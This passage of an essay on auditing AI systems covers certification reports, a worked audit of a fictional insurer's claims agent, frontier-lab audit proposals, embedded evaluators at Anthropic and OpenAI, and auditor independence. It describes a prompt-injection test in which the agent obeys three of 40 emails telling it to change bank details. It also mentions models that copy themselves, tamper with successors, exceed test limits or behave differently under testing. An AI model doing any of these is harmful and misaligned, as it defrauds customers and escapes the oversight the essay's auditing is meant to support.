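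The period an audit covers matters as much as its sample size. In SOC 2, a Type 1 report assesses whether controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. To test a monthly review of who can change the agent, a Type 1 auditor might read the procedure and look at one completed review. A Type 2 auditor would pick several months, ask for each month's review and check that the people flagged in it lost their access.

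A company with a new product may reasonably start with a Type 1 report, since it has no history to test, but a customer that relies on the same report two years later is taking a risk.

### Testing limits on an AI agent

One of Larkfield's controls allows the agent to read the policy for the claim it is handling, but not to read other policies, change a customer's bank details or release a payment. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page by a seller of testing software, places this kind of limit under AIUC-1's control D003, on restricting unsafe tool calls (requests by the agent to use another program, such as a database).

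The auditors begin with the documents. Larkfield's access policy lists six tools that the agent may use. The auditors export the live system's settings and find seven. The extra tool updates customer records, including bank details.

The auditors then interview people separately. The security manager believes that nobody can add a tool without her approval. An engineer says he added this one on June 9 for a two-week trial with one insurer and meant to remove it. The head of claims has never heard of it. All three are answering honestly, but the approval rule exists only in a document, and the software lets any engineer add a tool without approval.

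The technical test takes place on November 20, in a copy of the live system with made-up customers. The auditors use the agent's account to request policies unrelated to the claim it is handling. The database denies every request. This is strong evidence because the denials don't depend on how the model behaves.

Next they send the agent 40 claims emails with hidden instructions to replace the customer's bank details. The agent ignores 37 of them and obeys three. Even if it had ignored all 40, the auditors couldn't have called it safe. They could only have said, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of such attacks would succeed, and a criminal can send hundreds of emails. Removing the tool is a better safeguard than training the model to refuse.

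Finally, the auditors search the year's logs and find 12 changes to bank details, all from the June trial and all genuine. No customer has lost money, but the control failed for 164 days. An auditor who checked the settings on one random day of the year would have had a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The auditors write up the finding so that someone who wasn't there can follow it.

| Part of the finding | What the auditors write |
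|---|---|
| Criterion | The agent may not change bank details |
| Condition | From June 9 to November 20 it could do so through an unapproved tool |
| Evidence | Live settings, change log, three interviews, and three successful attacks out of 40 |
| Cause | The software does not enforce the approval rule, and nobody compares the live tools with the approved list |
| Possible effect | A criminal could redirect a claim payment by sending an email |
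| Rating | Major |

### The reply and the report

Larkfield receives the draft findings and may correct errors of fact. It accepts the dates but disputes the rating, arguing that a human approves every payment. The auditors ask to see the approval screen, which shows the amount and the customer's name but not whether the bank account has changed. They keep the rating because an employee would probably approve the redirected payment.

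This step can turn into a negotiation. The client, who pays the auditors' fee, may press them to soften a finding or remove the awkward system from scope. Desai argues that evaluators must be able to defend their evidence in such disputes. A written record of the draft, the reply and any changes lets an accreditation body or regulator see later who gave way.

What the insurers learn depends on the kind of report. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkfield has to correct a major failure before it receives a certificate, and the failure doesn't appear on the certificate. A Type 2 SOC 2 report on the same year would describe the failure, along with Larkfield's explanation, even after the repair, because the control didn't work for part of the period. Customers who ask only whether a supplier "has SOC 2" won't learn about such failures, since a company can hold a report that lists many exceptions.

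### Repairs and expiry

Larkfield deletes the extra tool within an hour. That removes the immediate danger, but another engineer could add another tool the next day. The auditors therefore want the software to block unapproved tools and an automatic check to compare the live list of tools with the approved list every night. To test the repair, they repeat the 40 attacks and try to add a harmless unapproved tool.

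The evidence then starts to go out of date. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year. Larkfield's agent would receive about 50 weekly updates between annual audits, or 13 between quarterly AIUC-1 tests, so the company should also have to report large changes, such as a new model or tool, as they happen.

A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but the threat has little force if it is never carried out. In December 2025, 263 South Korean companies held ISMS-P certificates. Twenty-seven of them had suffered data breaches, and none had ever lost its certificate. After a breach, the regulator could even cut a certified company's fine by up to half in recognition of its efforts to protect data. SK Telecom didn't qualify for this reduction because its certificate covered so little.

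That month the government adopted stricter rules. Certified companies can now lose the certificate for serious violations such as leaking data on more than 10 million people, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*. They can also lose it for refusing a follow-up check, according to MLex's *South Korea sets tougher standards to revoke security, privacy certifications* (2025).

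A wider reform followed in April 2026. Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm, describes a move from document reviews to visits, live demonstrations and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The certifiers will also face regular reliability checks.

### What audits cost and who can do them

Large companies pay a lot for this work. Schoenfeld found that about 29% of firms in the S&P 500 index of large American companies received SOC audits. These audits were associated with an extra $900,000 a year in audit-related fees, equivalent to 3,000 hours at $300 an hour. Alphabet, Google's parent, paid $6.2 million in 2018. These figures predate AI agents, and testing an agent adds to the cost.

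A 300-person firm would pay much less, but even a modest bill can be too much for a small firm. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish firms, several participants called the price of certification one of the main barriers. One firm had completed an ISO 27001 project and had its compliance checked, but did not get a certificate. Skipping the certificate is cheaper and may improve security just as much, but it gives customers less assurance.

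The IASME Cyber Assurance scheme is a low-cost option in Britain. Its first level costs between £320 and £600 plus tax, according to ICAEW, an accountants' institute. At this level, the firm assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. Auditors examine the firm's measures only at the second level. A sensible compromise for a company like Larkfield would be to spend most of the money on test attacks against the agent and less on reviewing policies that customers will never read.

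Spending more won't immediately produce more auditors with the right skills. An auditor needs to know both how to attack an agent and how to test whether a control kept working throughout a year, and someone experienced in auditing password policies or in attacking systems may have only one of those skills. Accounting firms are training their own staff, and Ernst & Young, for example, offers employees an in-house "Tech MBA". South Korea plans to track which auditors have AI expertise and to improve auditors' pay. Until there are more qualified auditors, a standard that demands deep testing of every agent will lead to either long waits for audits or shallow tests.

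### Do certified firms have fewer breaches?

Direct evidence is scarce, even for ISO/IEC 27001, which is much older than the AI standards. Some researchers have studied share prices instead. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), for instance, examines how they react when companies earn a certificate. These reactions reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what happens to the company's data.

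A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms could be badly misleading. Suppose that 500 careful firms each have a 2% yearly chance of a breach, that 500 careless ones each have a 6% chance, and that certification has no effect. If 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones get certified, the breach rate will be 2.8% in the certified group and 5.2% in the uncertified group, so certification would appear to cut breaches almost by half.

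Selection can also make security controls appear to cause breaches, because organisations that have had an incident may be more likely both to add controls and to have another incident. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years. Among organisations that reported a harmful incident at their first interview, the rate of gaining a full set of five basic security controls was 2.5 times the rate of losing it. Among those that reported none, the ratio was 1.1. At the next interview, 57% of the first group reported another harmful incident, compared with 16% of the second group reporting one.

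However, organisations that had suffered harm were no more likely than others to start claiming that they followed a formal standard. Business size could distort this comparison, because 24% of large businesses said they followed ISO 27001, compared with 16% of medium-sized ones, and attackers hit the largest businesses more often.

The South Korean figures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. About 10% of certified companies had suffered a breach, but it is unclear whether that is high without the rate among comparable uncertified companies. The figures do show that certification doesn't guarantee protection from a breach. A certificate's narrow scope doesn't explain every failure either, since the online retailer Coupang lost data on 33.7 million customers while holding a certificate that covered all its services.

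Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 American hospitals using a statistical model that allows security and compliance to influence each other. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on security. The study measured perceived compliance, which is weaker evidence than an outside audit. The result is still plausible, because a hospital that already protects its data well may gain little from proving it.

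The best evidence that auditing itself can reduce breaches comes from financial audits. When accountants audit an American public company, they also test the computer controls behind its accounts, including who can get into the systems. The audit regulator, the PCAOB, first inspected different audit firms in different years, and earlier research had found that these inspections led to better audits. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) therefore compares clients of newly inspected auditors with clients whose auditors had not yet been inspected.

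Clients of the inspected auditors became 0.4 percentage points less likely to suffer a breach in a given year, a fall of about 20%. The companies didn't choose when the inspections took place, and Liu compared each company with itself under the same auditor, so careful firms switching to better auditors can't explain the result. But the estimate was significant only at the 10% level, so there is a fair chance that it is noise.

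A second test gave a similar result. After one client suffered a breach, the auditor's other clients became less likely to suffer one, though the effect took at least two years to appear. The published version, Liu (2025), again finds significantly fewer breaches among clients of auditors that improved their testing of computer controls. Interviews with auditors and other professionals suggested two reasons: auditors alert companies to weaknesses in systems that hold both financial and customer data, and companies tighten their controls because they expect a test.

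Liu's work supports better testing more than it supports certificates, because all the companies in the study already had auditors and it was the quality of the auditing that changed. The study also concerns conventional computer systems. Its result is encouraging for the access limits on Larkfield's agent, which resemble the controls on those systems, but it gives little guidance on whether an audit would stop prompt injection.

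South Korea may soon provide a better test of whether certification reduces breaches. It plans to make ISMS-P compulsory from 2027 for companies above certain thresholds of revenue and personal data. Companies just above a threshold will have to get certified whether they are careful or not, while similar companies just below it can choose not to. If the first group then suffers fewer breaches, it will be much less likely that the difference arose because careful companies chose to get certified.

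## Audits of the companies that build the most capable models

Larkfield's auditors could learn most of what they needed from one agent, its tools and a year of logs. An audit of a frontier developer has to cover far more, because some of the worst failures could happen before the company releases anything, or in parts of the company that customers never see.

### What tests of a finished model miss

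Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. By then, a misbehaving model in internal use could have started an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tampered with its successor. According to Apollo, the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

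Frontier developers also have more to lose from theft. Larkfield uses another company's model, so it has no weights to steal. If a thief copies a frontier developer's weights, the safeguards on the public version no longer apply, so even a flawless audit of that version doesn't show that the stolen copy is safe. Brundage and colleagues say thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and think there are probably many more unreported cases.

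An "abstraction error" occurs when an auditor wrongly extends an accurate finding about one part of a company to the whole. An auditor might find no problems with the flagship model but miss an internal one with wider permissions. An engineer might relax a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still help with them when agent software chains many small steps together. The company might guard its public service closely but leave the computers that store the model weights exposed.

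Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine together the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Examining the hardware can reveal models that the company hasn't disclosed. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, and its records account for 97% of the hours they could have run in a year. The missing 3% may be repairs and idle time, but it would also be enough to run 12,000 chips for three months on an undisclosed model.

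### The 2026 proposal for frontier audits

The proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 covers four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks; unintended model behavior, such as permanently deleting important files; theft of or tampering with weights or data; and harms from the way people interact with AI, including emotional dependence and self-harm. The group checked these categories against 300 recent incidents in a public database, and the only incidents that fit none of them either did not involve frontier AI or did little harm.

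The fourth category goes well beyond AI security, and few people who can test a data centre's defences are also qualified to judge emotional dependence. The proposal therefore lets a lead auditor bring in specialists.

The proposal sets out eight principles. Audits should cover all four risks and examine the company as a whole. Auditors should be independent experts, get deep access under tight security, follow rigorous methods, state how confident they are, report clearly and keep monitoring after the first report. Several of these principles would be a marked change from an ordinary audit. Findings would lapse automatically when an assumption behind them failed, such as when the company changed the model, rather than on a fixed date. Auditors could also choose their own measures and widen the scope if something looked wrong. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but could not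 shop around for a lenient auditor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels AAL-1 to AAL-4, and each adds access to the one below it.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditors take on trust | What they can conclude | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through the same kind of interface customers use; some internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company tells them | They found no glaring problem in one system | Possible |
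| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Their samples are representative, and the company is not deceiving them | The company did what it said in the areas they examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and training data; the right to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Serious gaps and large hidden training runs are unlikely | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
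| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | The company is complying, even if it is determined to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Each level would treat the missing chip-hours differently. At AAL-1, the company might simply state in writing that it is training no other large model. At AAL-2, the auditors would read the records of who used the chips and question the engineers. They would probably catch sloppy bookkeeping but could miss a training run that managers had hidden. At AAL-3, they would track the use of computing power continuously, with cryptographic records that are hard to falsify. At AAL-4, they would also check the chips themselves, even destroying a few to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this highest level from arms control and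 suggest that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, and its dates for both assume that large investments would begin soon. It roughly estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Companies that spend billions on computing can afford this, so cost is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of experts and the companies' reluctance to share secrets.

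Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. It read unredacted internal material, including a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. The checklist helps prevent misunderstandings, but a dishonest company could give false answers.

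### RAND's security levels for model weights

An assurance level describes only how confident the auditors are, and they could be highly confident that a company protects its weights badly. To judge the protection itself, they need separate criteria. The best-known candidates come from RAND, an American research institute, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the strongest attack that each should probably stop.

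| Security level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker's opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | An attack by a crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
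| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each level is defined by a type of attacker, so auditors can test a developer's claim by imitating that attacker. If a developer says it has reached level 3, auditors could hire ten professionals to spend several months trying to steal the weights, with one posing as an employee. They could also count the copies of the weights and the people with access to them, since RAND recommends reducing both. Private auditors could not imitate a level 5 attack, so they would have to judge a claim to that level by the design of the defences and with help from intelligence agencies.

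RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was still out of reach, and some developers have since set lower targets. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends higher RAND levels for models with more dangerous abilities. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but not a state that specifically targeted the company, which places its goal below level 4. Outsiders have little beyond the developers' own descriptions to judge whether they have met their targets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Meta to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable and to have the framework audited.

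### METR's staff at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and proposed a way to check that they did. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage.

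Anthropic started with METR a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about the company's models would help criminals or competitors if it became public, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive material but cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

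METR published two documents three weeks after the announcement. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

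METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that evaluators can publicly disagree with the company they evaluate. METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

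The redactions have become more serious. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on another model's sabotage risk, counted five redactions, and judged that none hid much the public needed to know. By November, redactions covered most of the best evidence. The two reports cover different subjects, and research methods are especially valuable to competitors. Even so, giving evaluators closer access has widened the gap between what they know and what anyone else can check.

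### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, and two METR employees and a contractor spent six days on its premises investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Amodei's proposal. Ten days later, the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

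On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects others.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
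|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how fast AI speeds up research | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
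| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Transluce controls its report, but can publish nothing about internal-only models |
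| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers use Goodfire's own platform on OpenAI's models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members, though only to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is valuable because readers can use the refusals to decide where to look next.

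The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms. Outside auditors need access to a developer's internal systems largely because dangerous behaviour can appear before release. Transluce will examine at least one unreleased model, but the public will learn only about the released ones. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few people outside management will see them.

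Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken, but it also makes candid interviews harder to use, and auditors often learn from interviews that a written rule has no effect. Larkfield's auditors learned from an engineer that anyone could add a tool without approval, and they could prove it from the software. But an assessor who hears that a manager ignored a warning may find no record that proves it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can still report that it declined.

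In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it breaks Altman's pledge, but he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under a White House accord it signed with other companies. The company calls this a first phase, and it plans with Transluce to broaden access in early 2027, after the pilot. If that happens, much of the criticism will look premature.

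By Brundage and colleagues' standards, METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI had much of the access described for AAL-2 but a narrower scope. Transluce's six weeks of work were closer to AAL-1. All four OpenAI assessments concern the behaviour of models and the company's ability to understand or detect it. None covers whether a thief could copy the weights, so assessing AI security would still require an audit against something like RAND's security levels.

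### The comparison with bank examiners

Large American banks have long had government examiners working on their premises. Like METR's staff, these examiners see internal records and talk to employees every day, but they work for public agencies that have a legal right to the records and can order a bank to change. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic at the company's invitation. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

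METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential. It can publish.

Research on banking suggests that examiners can become lenient even when they have legal authority. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One interviewee had seen examiners come to share the outlook of the people they examined, a problem known as "capture", within three weeks. This evidence comes from interviews at one institution, but it closely matches the concern about embedded evaluators.

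*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, offers stronger evidence on leniency. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, which allowed the study to compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. State examiners seemed to be more lenient because they were concerned for the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study found no support for the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. The finding about jobs is mildly reassuring about evaluators who might later join an AI company, but the finding about resources is less reassuring about a six-person team evaluating a company with thousands of employees.

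Auditors can also find problems that never get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses but hadn't pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. An evaluator embedded in an AI company can press for fixes only by telling the board or the public. Redactions therefore do more harm in AI than confidentiality does in banking, where the regulator can act on findings that nobody else sees.

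The rotation study suggests that audits would improve if a second team looked at the same evidence. None of Anthropic's other evaluators has enough access to repeat METR's work.

### Objections from Chiodo and Edwards

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's proposal "extremely naive" in an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. He argues that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. But he fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will befriend them and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

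Chiodo's two points conflict, since the conversations that make an audit useful also create the friendships. Rotation could help. For example, an evaluator might spend six months inside a company and then hand over to a colleague who has never met the staff. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between the companies and their auditors, and OpenAI's protocols include some form of these. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against complete capture, but the evidence is limited because most of them predate the employee-like access and three weeks is too short for friendships to form.

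Amodei says Anthropic could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game", and Edwards expects commercial and political motives to decide what is removed. November's assessment partly supports both critics, because Anthropic left METR's conclusions in place but removed much of the evidence for openly commercial reasons. Chiodo still goes too far, because publishing some details of a company's defences would help a thief. A better rule would let someone other than the company decide disputed redactions, and give a regulator the full report in every case.

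Chiodo also wants an audit team to match the development team role for role. Six people can't do that, but they don't have to if several organisations split the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Deciding what to measure is harder. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing has put "the cart before the horse", because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Her objection is much weaker for the security of model weights, where auditors can already check who has access and try to break in.

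Outside evaluators bring security risks of their own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the most sensitive work on their own premises and machines, which reduces the risk of leaks but leaves the companies in control of the equipment their examiners use.

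## Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

Larkfield chose and paid its own auditors, as companies almost everywhere do. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the auditee hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. Auditors are therefore paid by the organisations that a harsh report would hurt. The people who rely on the report, such as Larkfield's insurers, usually have no say in who writes it.

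### What a harsh finding costs the auditor

A company that wants a favourable report can narrow the audit's scope, look for a lenient firm or buy other services from its auditor. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design an AI developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. The September 2026 accord between AI companies and the White House calls for outside assessments, but Desai points out that it doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified or set out how to handle conflicts of interest.

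The company may never have to ask for a favour, because the auditor knows what it stands to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor makes a profit of $15,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for eight more years. If a harsh finding carries a 25% risk of losing the client, it costs the auditor $30,000 on average (0.25 × 8 × $15,000). Suppose also that an auditor caught softening a finding would lose $1 million in fines, damages and other business. Softening then pays whenever

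chance of getting caught × $1 million < $30,000,

or whenever the chance is below 3%. If the auditor also makes $100,000 a year from consulting for the same client, the harsh finding costs it $230,000, and softening pays at any chance below 23%.

Many auditors would never reason this way, but even honest auditors can be biased. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

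The collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001 showed how much consulting income can matter to an auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Weeks later, Enron complained about an internal Andersen expert who had objected to its accounting, and Andersen took the expert off Enron matters. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors of public companies from selling those companies many kinds of consulting.

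AI evaluators who take no fee can face a similar conflict. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse its author access to the next model, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models can't easily do without that access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

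Factories paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery, and the plant could not pick another. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places.

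In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Each plant had a 20% chance of a back-check. If those chances were independent, a team that invented its results for 15 plants would have had a 3.5% chance of escaping every check (0.8 to the power of 15).

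Under the old rules, auditors often filed false reports. They reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust from factory boilers), usually just below it. Back-checks found that 59% of readings exceeded the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per audit | 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
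| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the new rules didn't simply attract better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when pollution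 exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when a plant was just over it. Honest audits changed what factories did mainly where a serious penalty was likely, which is strong evidence that audits work best alongside enforcement.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty, because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate roughly in half. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules didn't change that.

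The experiment also can't show how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped. But without back-checks, auditors could have skipped the measurements and still collected the higher fee. If back-checks had been the only reform, plants could still have hired auditors known for leniency.

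Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of reducing pollution, and produced benefits of about $7,300. The regulator found the results convincing. In 2015 it issued new guidelines requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019), which supported the research, reports that the regulator also acted on the advice to set auditors' fees in advance.

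### What makes factory auditors report more

Who is on the audit team matters, as well as who pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The auditors checked whether suppliers to multinational brands followed rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain its results.

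| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| A member of an earlier audit team returns | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken seven more courses | About 1 more |
| The team is all women, not all men | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed, not all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

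Auditors also reported more violations as they gained experience, though each extra year added less. Courses in auditing skills clearly increased the number of violations they reported, but graduate degrees did not. This is useful for AI because a firm could teach an experienced auditor to attack an agent much faster than it could recruit someone with a doctorate in machine learning.

Who paid had a far smaller effect than the whole Gujarat package. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its own audit probably had less power to shop around for an auditor than a plant in Gujarat. The study also counts reported violations without checking them, so it can't show whether a team that reports more is more thorough or just fussier.

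### Two audits that missed the problem

An auditor can be free of financial pressure and still examine too little. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under European law. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't test the implants or read the business records, which could have shown how little approved gel PIP was buying. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

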